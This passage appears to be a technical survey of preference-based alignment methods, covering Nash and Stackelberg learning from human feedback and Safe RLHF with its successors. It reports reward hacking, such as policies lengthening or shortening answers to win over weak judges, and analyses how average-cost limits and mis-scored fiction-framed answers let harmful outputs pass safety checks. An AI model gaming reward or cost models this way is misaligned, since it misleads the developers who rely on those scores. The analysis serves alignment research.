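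GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, supplied the opponent's answers and judged the test, so some of DNO's gain may come from sounding more like GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 13.6 points with GPT-4o's ratings and 8.4 with Llama 3.1 70B's, but this may be because GPT-4o is the better rater. Mistral's average answer grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506, which is consistent with reward hacking.

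Tuning and computation also make the methods harder to compare. Two learning rates gave results 5 to 10 points apart against an older GPT-4 opponent, which is as large as many of the gaps between methods. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion from their own SPPO and online DPO runs, which had little tuning and ended slightly below the starting model. A full DNO run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, and each configuration was run once.

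Offline training without a game can also produce high scores. Tsai and colleagues cite a published result of 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

### Exploration

A policy that learns only from its own samples may never see a response that would beat it. The equilibrium can multiply the reference policy's odds by up to exp(1/τ), so a response that the reference policy almost never gives may have most of the equilibrium's probability. The *Efficient Exploration* paper proves a worst case in which INPO needs on the order of exp(1/(4τ)) samples to make progress. That is about 270,000 samples at τ = 0.02 and about 70 billion at τ = 0.01.

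The formula gives a worst-case number of samples, around 10⁴³ for the τ of 0.0025 or less used in the experiments. INPO still improved by 17 points in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, so good chat answers are evidently not as rare in the starting model as the worst case assumes.

The proposed remedy, *exploratory Nash preference optimisation* (ENPO), trains a second policy to sample where the data collected so far gives the least information about the current policy's weaknesses. It also adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the last. In theory this removes the exponential factor, but the number of samples needed per round grows as the cube of the round number. DENPO is an approximation for language models that needs less computation.

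At the default step size, DENPO scored 44.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and INPO scored 45.8%. With a step eight times larger, DENPO rose to 47.9% while INPO fell to 26.8%, below the starting model's score. These are averages of three training runs. DENPO tolerates large steps much better, but its advantage over a well-tuned INPO is only about 2 points. The main comparison changes exploration and stabilisation together, so it doesn't show whether exploration helped.

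### Use in released models

None of these papers reports that a laboratory has used a Nash method in a released assistant, and their language-model experiments use open models with at most 9 billion parameters. This is weak evidence about what laboratories do privately, since they seldom publish full training methods. The compute required could be one obstacle to adoption. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model tests because existing implementations would have needed about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

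StepFun trained Step 3.5 Flash to beat a fixed reference response, so the objective resembles IPO's and does not lead to a Nash equilibrium.

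## Stackelberg learning from human feedback, an answer and its revision

In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), which Pásztor and colleagues proposed in December 2025, the Follower sees the Leader's answer and tries to beat it, whereas in NLHF neither player sees the other's answer before giving its own. Training therefore teaches the Leader to give answers that are hard to improve on and the Follower to revise them. Developers can use the Leader alone, or also run the Follower and show users its revision.

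Other methods are also called Stackelberg. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) uses the same setup to study what happens when developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses. In SLHF both players are policies and the preference model stays fixed, so results for those methods are not evidence about SLHF.

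### The objective and its solution

Let π(y|x) be the Leader's policy and ω(y'|x,y) the Follower's, which depends on the Leader's answer as well as the prompt. The objective is

max over π of min over ω of E[ p(y ≻ y'|x) + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) ] − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E averages over the prompts, the Leader's answers and the Follower's replies. Each player has its own reference policy and its own penalty weight. The Follower's penalty has a plus sign because the Follower is minimising.

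Pásztor and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution when both weights are positive and the reference policies give every response some probability. The way to find it is to start with the second move. Once the Leader has answered y, the Follower faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the score of a reply is its chance of beating y. Leaving out x, the solution is

ω*(y'|y) = ω_ref(y'|y) · exp( p(y' ≻ y)/τ_F ) / Z(y).

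This reply depends on the answer y but not on how often the Leader gives it. By the same algebra as in RLHF, the best value the Follower can reach is τ_F · ln Z(y), which leaves the Leader with

s(y) = 1 − τ_F · ln Z(y).

The Leader's problem is then also an RLHF problem, with s(y) as the score, so π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/τ_L). SLHF drops the Bradley–Terry scores but still gives each response a single score, which measures how well it withstands revision.

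In the running example, with even reference policies and both weights at 0.1, the scores are 0.47 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.35 for C. The Leader gives A 50% of the time, B 35% and C 15%. After A, the Follower replies with C 69% of the time, repeats A 25% of the time and gives B 6% of the time.

The proof by Pásztor and colleagues scores the Leader by its win rate against the Follower's reply and omits the Follower's penalty, which is part of the objective. That score would give 57%, 32% and 11% instead, though the solution is unique under either score. The full score is consistent with *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026), which solves a general family of Leader–Follower games.

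### Why the Leader need not randomise

Without the penalties, the Follower picks the reply most likely to beat the answer it sees. For each answer y, the Leader then gets y's worst-case support, the smallest value of p(y ≻ y') over all replies y'. A Leader that randomises gets an average of these values, which can't exceed the largest, so always giving the answer with the largest value is optimal.

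A Nash player randomises because its rival can't see the answer. In rock–paper–scissors, mixing evenly is best when the choice is hidden, but a player who has to show it first loses every time, even after randomising. In most Stackelberg games the second player knows only the first player's strategy. If that were true here and there were no penalties, the Leader's problem would be the same as in NLHF.

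Seeing the answer also gives the Follower an advantage. As in NLHF, no Leader can guarantee more than 1/2, but without a Condorcet winner the Leader usually gets less. In the running example, the worst-case support is 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C, so the Leader always answers A. The Follower responds to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B.

### The maximin voting rule

Choosing the option with the best worst-case support is an old voting rule, called maximin or the Simpson–Kramer method. It is a reasonable way to choose when majority preferences form a cycle, because it minimizes the largest majority that prefers any single alternative to the chosen option.

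When there is a Condorcet winner, maximin always elects it, so the Leader and the NLHF policy give the same answer. In the colour example, both answer blue, while RLHF answers red.

When there is no Condorcet winner, though, maximin can choose an option that loses to every other option. Suppose a model can give three versions of one answer, A1, A2 and A3, or a different answer, B. Sixty percent of people prefer every version of A to B, and the other 40% prefer B to all of them. Among the versions, two thirds of people prefer A1 to A2, two thirds prefer A2 to A3, and two thirds prefer A3 to A1. Each version's worst-case support is 33%, while B's is 40%, so the Leader answers B, which 60% of people like least. If everyone's ranking were reversed, B would win again, this time as the first choice of 60%.

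Neither NLHF nor RLHF with evenly compared pairs would answer B here. If A had only one version, the Leader wouldn't either, since A would beat B by 60 to 40. Voting theorists call this sensitivity to near copies a failure of independence of clones. It matters for language models because they can phrase any answer in many ways. The failure occurs only if people prefer some versions to others. If they were indifferent, each version would have a worst-case support of 50%, and the Leader would choose one of them.

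### Training both players in one network

The training algorithm, *StackelbergGDA*, updates both policies at the same time. GDA stands for gradient descent–ascent, because the Leader's updates increase the objective while the Follower's decrease it. The Follower's learning rate is κ times the Leader's, with κ normally above 1. A faster Follower stays close to its best reply, so the Leader learns from roughly the revision it will eventually face.

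To save memory, Pásztor and colleagues use one network for both roles. As the Leader, the network sees only the user's prompt. As the Follower, it sees the prompt, its own first answer, and then the request "Improve the previous answer!" For each prompt, training works as follows:

- The network writes an answer y, then a revision y'.
- The preference model estimates p(y ≻ y'|x).
- A policy-gradient step makes y more likely if it held up well, and y' more likely if it beat y. Each has its KL penalty, and the Follower's part of the loss has weight κ.

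This takes two responses per prompt, as in most Nash methods, and avoids Nash-MD's costly sampling from a mixture of two models. (The printed loss subtracts the Follower's penalty where the objective would add it, which is probably a misprint.)

For the idealised version, which stores every response's probability in a table, Pásztor and colleagues proved only that the average of all past policies approaches the solution. They left open whether the latest policy does too (last-iterate convergence). Formenti and colleagues have since proved this for a related algorithm, which combines the current policy with the reference policy before each step, much as Nash-MD does. The bound on each player's distance from the solution is multiplied by 1 − ητ at every step, where η is that player's step size and τ is its penalty weight. If ητ = 0.1 for the Leader, its bound halves about every seven steps.

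The proof depends on the order of play. The Follower's best reply to a given answer never changes during training, so the Follower can't cycle the way players can in Nash self-play. Once the Follower's replies settle, the Leader's scores do too, which gives the Leader a fixed target.

None of this covers neural networks. Formenti and colleagues found that training them was often unstable and very sensitive to the two players' learning rates. They got stable runs by starting both players at the same rate and gradually raising the Follower's to 2.5 times the Leader's.

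### Does the Follower help a user who tries again?

Pásztor and colleagues also present SLHF as a way to serve individual users. Training follows the preferences of a population, but a user who dislikes an answer can ask for another, and the Follower can supply it. In their example, where the three groups are equally large and there are no penalties, NLHF gives A, B and C a third of the time each. A user whose favourite is A then has a 1 − (2/3)² = 56% chance of seeing it within two tries and a 70% chance within three.

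The SLHF Leader gains nothing by favouring any of the three answers, so suppose it also picks each with equal probability. The Follower then moves around the cycle from A to C to B. Two tries cover two different answers, which gives a 67% chance of including the user's favourite, and three tries always include it.

The whole gain comes from not repeating an answer. Any model that gives a different answer each time reaches the same 67% and 100%. With the unequal groups of the running example, the Follower's order is not even the best one for finding favourites:

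| How the model gives further answers | Favourite seen within one try | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLHF: A, then C, then B | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| NLHF, with independent draws | 34.5% | 55% | 69% |
| NLHF, without repeats | 34.5% | 67% | 100% |
| RLHF, without repeats: B, then A, then C | 35% | 75% | 100% |

SLHF does badly on the second try because only 25% of people like C best. But the Follower's aim is to find an answer people prefer to A, and everyone who doesn't rank A first prefers C to A. C is the safer choice for a user who wants something better than the last answer and will stop there.

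When there is a Condorcet winner, the unpenalised Follower doesn't help a dissatisfied user. In the colour example, the Follower's best reply to blue is to repeat it, so the two people who prefer red never see red. Asking for a different answer would serve them better. Pásztor and colleagues didn't test this. Formenti and colleagues ask their Follower for "a different, higher-quality answer", but they train it for another purpose.

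### The experiment with small models

Pásztor and colleagues took their preference data from HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained one Bradley–Terry reward model for each attribute, with simpler and shorter responses scoring higher on complexity and verbosity. The preference function is the share of the five models that score one response at least as high as the other.

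This vote produced a cycle among 20 responses on 57% of the test prompts. The training signal was therefore cyclic, but this is weak evidence that people's preferences are. The reward models for coherence, helpfulness and correctness agreed with the human ratings on only 59 to 61% of comparisons, and small panels of noisy voters easily produce cycles.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 1,000 steps with each of three methods, including RLOO to represent RLHF and Nash-MD to represent NLHF. The table shows how often the preference model chose each row's response over each column's.

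| | Over the starting model | Over RLOO | Over Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| SLHF Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| SLHF Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The Leader ties with Nash-MD. The Follower beats Nash-MD, and it beats the Leader's answer 60.5% of the time. However, the same preference model supplied the training feedback and judged the responses. The table therefore shows how often that model preferred each method's answers, which may be quite different from how good the answers are.

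The RLOO policy answered with the same apology for not discussing politics, yet the preference model rated it above the starting model 59% of the time. In a later run, a 1.5-billion-parameter Leader trained with κ = 1 won 85% of comparisons with its starting model, the best result of any setting, by giving short replies that asked for more information. SLHF can evidently exploit a weak preference model as well as other methods can.

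The comparison also gives the Follower twice as many responses to work with. Pásztor and colleagues allowed for this in a further test, in which each method and the starting model got the same number of tries. For each attribute, its own reward model kept the best response from each side. These are the average rates at which each method beat the starting model:

| Tries allowed | RLOO | Nash-MD | SLHF |
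|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 46.4% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 33.8% | 71.8% | 76.5% |

SLHF still leads Nash-MD with two tries by about 5 points, so the Follower's benefit doesn't come only from extra sampling. Further revisions add nothing on average. They raise the scores for correctness, helpfulness and coherence but lower those for brevity and simplicity.

### Is the Follower really revising?

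Asking a model to improve an answer helps little if the model hasn't been trained to revise. The starting model's revisions beat its own first answers 55% of the time, compared with 49% for Nash-MD. The SLHF Follower's revisions beat its Leader's answers 61% of the time. The Follower also improved answers from models it had never trained with, and its revisions of Nash-MD's answers won 60% of comparisons.

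Compared with the first table, these results look less like revision. In that table, the Follower had read only its own Leader's answer, yet it beat Nash-MD's answers 59.4% of the time. Reading the Nash-MD answer first raised that only to 60.0%. The rate rose from 80.0% to 80.3% against the starting model, and from 65.6% to 66.5% against RLOO. The Follower seems to have learned to write answers that beat most others, with little tailoring to the answer it reads, whereas the Follower in the theory would choose a different reply for each answer.

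Part of the Follower's lead over the Leader may also come from the weighting. These results use κ = 5, which gives the Follower's role five times the weight in the loss. With κ = 1, the Follower's win rate over the starting model was 2 points higher than the Leader's (78% against 76%), compared with 8 points higher at κ = 5 (81% against 72%).

The tie with Nash-MD did not hold in larger models. The Leader won 38% of comparisons with Nash-MD at 1.5 billion parameters and 36% at 3 billion, while the Follower won 51% and 49%. SLHF therefore needed two responses, the Leader's and then the Follower's, to match one from Nash-MD, even though it trained for 2,000 steps and Nash-MD for 1,500. The 3-billion-parameter Leader was still improving when training stopped, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

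### The experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model

For a more realistic test, Pásztor and colleagues trained the supervised version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The training feedback came from a 70-billion-parameter Skywork model, which compared the Leader's and Follower's responses. This time, the judge was separate from the training feedback. The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, and IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as length limits. The last row shows an existing DPO model trained from the same starting point on the same prompts.

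| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| SLHF Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| SLHF Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

Both players improved greatly on AlpacaEval, and the Leader also became better at following instructions. The Follower scored nearly 10 points lower than the Leader on IFEval, so a revision can score well with the judge while breaking an instruction that the first answer followed. The starting model already had this weakness before training. Its score dropped to 59.9% when it was asked to revise its own answers, perhaps because of the longer context, and training recovered 2 points of the drop. Pásztor and colleagues suggest adding a verifiable reward for following instructions.

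SLHF's lead over DPO depends on the correction for length, without which DPO beats both players. The training data also differed between the DPO model, which used a fixed set of responses and judgements from stronger models, and SLHF, which used fresh samples and a 70-billion-parameter judge in a run that took about 1,300 GPU-hours. Pásztor and colleagues trained no Nash or RLHF policy in this setting, so the gains could come mostly from online training with a good judge, as they probably did in the experiments with Nash methods.

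### A retrial, and another use for the game

Formenti and colleagues retrained the SLHF Leader and Nash-MD from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using the same preference model, 2,000 prompts, 63 steps and two responses per prompt for both. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared their answers to 500 new prompts, giving 11 verdicts on each pair. The SLHF Leader's answers won 54.9% of the time.

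This comparison reverses the earlier result at the same model size, and it is better evidence than the original because the judge took no part in training. But the runs were very short, and Formenti and colleagues didn't compare either policy with the starting model, so the difference may reflect early progress more than final performance. They also tested their own Leader, which had never been trained on human preferences. It did just as well, scoring 54.9% against Nash-MD and 50.7% against the SLHF Leader.

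That third Leader came from a different game, built to find errors in preference models. Five preference models compare each pair of responses. The Follower looks for replies on which the five disagree, and the Leader looks for answers that keep this disagreement low whatever the Follower replies. The comparisons that cause the most disagreement are good candidates for new labels.

Training raised the share of comparisons above a fixed level of disagreement from 10% to 34%. The share that both exceeded that level and contradicted the DeepSeek judge rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. But over all comparisons, the average verdict of the five models contradicted the judge less often after training (19%, down from 34%), so the game is useful for finding errors that disagreement reveals, not errors in general. Formenti and colleagues haven't yet tested whether relabelling these comparisons makes a preference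 model more reliable.

The SLHF Follower performs a similar search as a side effect of its training. It is trained to produce responses that the preference model ranks above the Leader's, and a response that the model overrates serves as well as a better one. Formenti and colleagues argue that preference models are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose there are K possible responses, each pair has the same number of labels, and a single set of scores explains everyone's choices. A method that fits scores can pool all the comparisons involving a response, but one that estimates each pair separately can't, so the upper bound on the second method's largest error is about √K times as large.

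The argument compares upper bounds on error, not actual errors, and what a neural preference model learns from one pair also affects its predictions for others. The argument does show that a model able to represent cycles needs more data to be equally reliable where no cycles exist. This applies to both NLHF and SLHF, and in SLHF the Leader's score for an answer can depend on a single overrated reply.

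## Safe RLHF, helpfulness under a limit on harm

RLHF, NLHF and SLHF all learn from a labeler's single overall choice between two responses. When a user asks for something dangerous, the more helpful response is usually the more harmful one, so the labeler has to weigh helpfulness against safety in that one choice. Suppose ten labelers compare a refusal with detailed instructions for making a weapon. All ten agree that the instructions are more helpful and that the refusal is safer. Six put safety first and choose the refusal, and four choose the instructions. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the refusal higher by ln(6/4), about 0.4, as if people had a mild preference between two similar answers. The choices don't record that all ten labelers agreed on which response was more helpful and which was safer.

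Safe RLHF collects the two judgements separately. It then maximises helpfulness under a limit on harm.

### Separate labels

Dai and colleagues first have labelers mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include violence, self-harm, privacy violations and "controversial topics, politics". The labelers then rank the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, ignoring the other criterion each time.

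To test the separation of helpfulness from safety, the team also collected a single overall preference for responses from the first round of training. Labelers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time on the overall preference, 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Researchers checked a tenth of the labels and agreed with at least 90% of the separate ones and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. The researchers' agreement is weaker evidence, because the team's rule was to accept a batch of labels only if it reached 90% agreement.

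### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model is a network of the same design that gives each response a cost, c(x,y), which is higher for more harmful responses. For each pair, let y_w be the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss is

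−ln σ(c(x,y_w) − c(x,y_l)) − ln σ(s_w · c(x,y_w)) − ln σ(s_l · c(x,y_l)).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves the zero point of the cost arbitrary, and the other two terms fix it. Dai and colleagues explain these two terms by comparing each response with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is exactly 0. Labelling a response unsafe then means judging it more harmful than the borderline one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of that judgement is σ(c), where c is the response's cost.

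The model therefore gives a response with a cost of 2 an 88% chance of being unsafe. On test data, the first cost model matched 95.6% of the safety labels and 74.5% of the harmlessness rankings. In the two later rounds, accuracy on the safety labels was about 85%.

### The limit and the multiplier

Ideally, the policy would earn the highest average reward while every response it could give, to every prompt, had a cost of 0 or less. Training can't enforce this. A language model gives almost any text some probability, and a program can check only the responses it samples. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average cost instead:

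maximise E[r(x,y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ b.

The averages run over both prompts and responses, and developers choose the limit b. To solve the problem, Safe RLHF uses the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the *multiplier*:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of E[r] − λ · (E[c] − b) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Training alternates between two updates. With λ fixed, PPO trains the policy on the combined score r − λc, so RLHF's exact solution applies with that score in place of the reward. The program then compares a moving average of the cost with the limit and sets

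λ_new = λ · exp( α · λ · (average cost − b) ),

where α is a learning rate. If λ = 1, α = 0.01 and the average cost is 5 above the limit, λ rises to 1.05. If the average is 5 below the limit, λ falls to 0.95. Harm becomes more expensive while the policy is over the limit and cheaper once it is under. The method needs a good deal of memory, because developers have to train a cost model as well as a reward model and a policy.

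### What an average limit permits

Suppose the policy can answer a dangerous request in three ways. The last four columns give the combined score r − λc.

| Response | Reward | Cost | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1/3 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 2 | 6 |
| Safe partial help | 2 | −1 | 2.20 | 2.33 | 3 | 5 |
| Full harmful help | 3 | +2 | 2.60 | 2.33 | 1 | −3 |

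With no KL penalty and a limit of 0, always giving partial help would keep the average cost below the limit, so the policy can earn more reward by sometimes giving the harmful answer. If it gives the harmful answer with probability q and partial help otherwise, the average cost is 3q − 1, which reaches 0 at q = 1/3. The best policy under the limit therefore gives the harmful answer one time in three, for an average reward of 2.33. The multiplier is 1/3, the only value at which partial help and the harmful answer have equal scores. It is also the amount by which the best average reward would rise if the limit were raised by 1.

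With a limit of −1, the policy never gives the harmful answer and always gives partial help. Lowering the limit to −1.5 would make it refuse half the time.

The KL penalty weakens this protection. If the reference policy gives the three responses equally often and τ = 1, the best policy under a limit of 0 gives the harmful answer 37% of the time. Under a limit of −1, the best policy still gives it 8% of the time, because a quarter of its responses are refusals, whose low costs offset those of the harmful answers.

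The limit also averages over prompts, so low-cost answers to other prompts in the training set can offset harmful ones. Suppose the training set has one recipe request for every dangerous request, and the answer to each recipe request has a cost of −4. The policy could then give the harmful answer to every dangerous request and still average (−4 + 2)/2 = −1, which meets even the stricter limit.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

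Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model that often answered dangerous requests. In each of three rounds, they generated responses with the latest model, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that got past its safeguards to the prompt set.

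As the model improved, the share of labelled pairs in which both responses were unsafe fell from 44% of roughly 31,000 in the first round to 6% of 33,000 in the third, according to the published version of the paper.

On a separate set of prompts, people labelled 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model after three rounds. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the team converted the results to Elo ratings. In the human comparisons, the third-round model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. In GPT-4's comparisons, it scored 245 and 268 points higher.

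These large improvements also reflect three rounds of fresh data and the new attack prompts, which could have helped ordinary RLHF too. The team tested ordinary RLHF only on the first round's responses, using the single overall preference. Ordinary RLHF made the model much more helpful but reduced harm far less than Safe RLHF did.

### Is a moving multiplier better than a fixed weight?

A simpler method trains on r − νc, the reward minus the cost times a fixed weight ν. In the worked example without a KL penalty, the model always gives the harmful answer if ν is below 1/3, partial help if ν is between 1/3 and 2, and a refusal if ν is above 2. Developers would have to find the middle range by trial and error, and it shifts whenever they retrain the reward or cost model.

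Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 and had GPT-4 compare the trained models with Alpaca-7B. The lowest weights (0.01 and 0.5) and the highest (5, 10 and 100) improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did.

That last result can't come from the objective alone. With a KL penalty, each weight has exactly one optimal policy, so a fixed weight equal to Safe RLHF's final multiplier would have the same optimum. The right weight may have been between the values tested, or a changing multiplier may help during training. Either way, Safe RLHF's clearest advantage is that it finds the weight automatically.

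Alternating updates can be unstable. In the worked example, the best policy always gives the harmful answer when the multiplier is just below 1/3 and never gives it when the multiplier is just above 1/3. The policy could keep switching between the two, with only the average of past policies meeting the limit. Nash learning has the same difficulty with last-iterate convergence, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a similar remedy, an optimistic version of the updates.

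### RePO: a penalty on each harmful response

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term *safety compensation* for the way very safe responses offset harmful ones when the limit applies to average cost. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of +5, so the average is −2.5 and the policy counts as safe. They also fine-tuned a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model safer.

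Their method, *rectified policy optimisation* (RePO), maximises

E[ r − λ · max(c, 0) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A safe response now gets no credit for being even safer, so it can't offset a harmful one. The multiplier never falls, and it rises as long as any sampled response has a positive cost. In the worked example without a KL penalty, the harmful answer scores 3 − 2λ, which drops below partial help's score of 2 once λ passes 1/2. From then on the policy always gives partial help. It never switches to refusal, however large λ becomes, because partial help still scores 2 and refusal still scores 0.

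Peng and colleagues prove that this objective is equivalent to limiting the cost of every response if the multiplier can grow without bound. In practice they cap it, and the KL penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference policy might give. RePO therefore makes harmful responses rarer but does not rule them out.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The cost model in the table comes from Peking University, where Dai and colleagues developed Safe RLHF. RePO was also trained with this cost model.

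| Starting model | Training | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

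Safety compensation occurred in a real model, Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF. Its average cost was −12.5, far below any limit that Dai and colleagues set, but 9.4% of its responses had a positive cost.

GPT-4 and the cost model mostly rated different prompts, so the two columns of safety rates are not directly comparable. But for Alpaca-7B, the gap between them was 20 points before training, 24 after RePO and 39 after Safe RLHF, and the pattern is the same for Llama 3.2. Some of the safety improvement that the cost model measured for Safe RLHF may therefore not be real.

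### HC-RLHF: a test before release

Even an average limit can fail on new prompts, because training estimates the average from samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents HC-RLHF, which sets some prompts aside for a final test. During training, the method adds a margin to the average cost, based on how much the costs vary, and keeps the total under the limit. The finished policy then answers the reserved prompts. If the average cost of n responses is m and their standard deviation is S, the method computes

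m + t · S/√n,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. HC-RLHF returns the policy only if this upper bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

If the usual statistical assumptions hold, the chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a policy can pass even if it often gives harmful answers. In the worked example, a policy that gives the harmful answer 30% of the time has an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1.37. If 1,000 test responses have the same average and standard deviation, the upper bound is −0.1 + 0.06 = −0.04, so the policy passes under a limit of 0.

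The guarantee also requires users' prompts to resemble the test prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* acknowledges that people may rephrase requests to get past the safeguards, which would weaken the guarantee. If the policy fails the test, the result is "no solution", which the theory counts as safe by definition. But developers may then go back to the original model, and a starting model like Alpaca-7B could be much more harmful than the policy that failed.

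In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every policy passed the test and stayed within the limit on a large separate dataset. With 95% confidence, 30 successes rule out only failure rates above about 10%. In another experiment with one run per setting, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

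The cost model in these experiments omits the safety-label terms of Dai and colleagues' loss. Without those terms, a cost of 0 need not mark the border between safe and unsafe, so it is unclear how passing the test relates to harm. The version of Safe RLHF in the comparison used the same cost model, so it lacked one of the main parts of the original method.

### CS-RLHF: a fixed penalty and a different cost model

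Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispense with the changing multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − b, 0)

with a fixed λ, together with the usual KL penalty. They prove that if rewards are at most R in size, a weight of R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit. (The proof takes the best safe policy's average reward to be at least zero. If rewards can be negative, the weight has to be twice as large.)

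The word "certifiable" may suggest more than this theorem provides. The penalty applies to the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues state, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. In the worked example without a KL penalty, any λ above 1/3 leads to the same policy as Safe RLHF, which gives the harmful answer one time in three.

CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. The cost is the classifier's estimated probability that a response is unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that rankings can push a safe response's cost above zero because other responses are safer still, and they give an example with only five responses.

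The example doesn't quite match Dai and colleagues' loss. It counts one safety label per response, so comparisons soon outnumber labels. In their loss, every pair adds a label term for each of its two responses, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. With the example's numbers, where the safer response has a cost of −0.9, their loss would give the other safe response a cost of −0.45, which is negative, as a safe response's cost should be.

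Experiments also conflict on using a safety classifier's output as the cost. Dai and colleagues found that training with it reduced harm much less than training with their cost model. People who compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, many of them written to get around safeguards, found CS-RLHF less harmful on 677 and more harmful on 455. They also found it more helpful on 602 and less helpful on 503. The two teams used different data, and CS-RLHF changes the penalty as well as the cost model, so this comparison can't show that a classifier is generally better.

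### Limits on the worst responses

Several papers from 2026 limit the most harmful responses more strictly than a limit on average cost does. A common measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of responses. In the worked example without a KL penalty, a CVaR limit of 0 allows the harmful answer α/3 of the time. That is one time in three when α = 1, which is the ordinary limit on the average, and one time in thirty when α = 0.1. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the policy the chosen α along with the prompt, so one model can answer at several levels of caution.

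*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. Ideally, the new policy's worst response in a hundred would be no more harmful than the reference policy's worst in a hundred, and likewise at every other rank. This condition is called *first-order stochastic dominance*.

Their training objective is looser. It adds up the improvements at all ranks, counting ranks that get worse as zero, and requires the total to reach a set level. Suppose the reference policy's costs are −1 half the time and +2 half the time, and a new policy's costs are −2 nine times in ten and +10 otherwise. The improvements add up to 2.1, although the worst tenth of responses is 8 points more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues note that a good total doesn't by itself prove dominance. Developers can give the most harmful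 ranks more weight, but deterioration there still doesn't reduce the total. In their experiments, the method produced safer answers than Safe RLHF, including on a test set of unfamiliar harmful requests, and was about as helpful.

### When the cost model is wrong

All these limits apply to the learned cost, which can differ from actual harm. Suppose the harmful answer in the worked example has a second version, phrased as fiction, and the cost model mistakenly gives it a cost of −1. With a reward of 3, this version beats partial help at every multiplier. Without a KL penalty, the policy would give it every time under Safe RLHF, RePO, HC-RLHF and CS-RLHF. The policy would pass HC-RLHF's final test because every sampled response would have a negative learned cost, even though every answer would be harmful.

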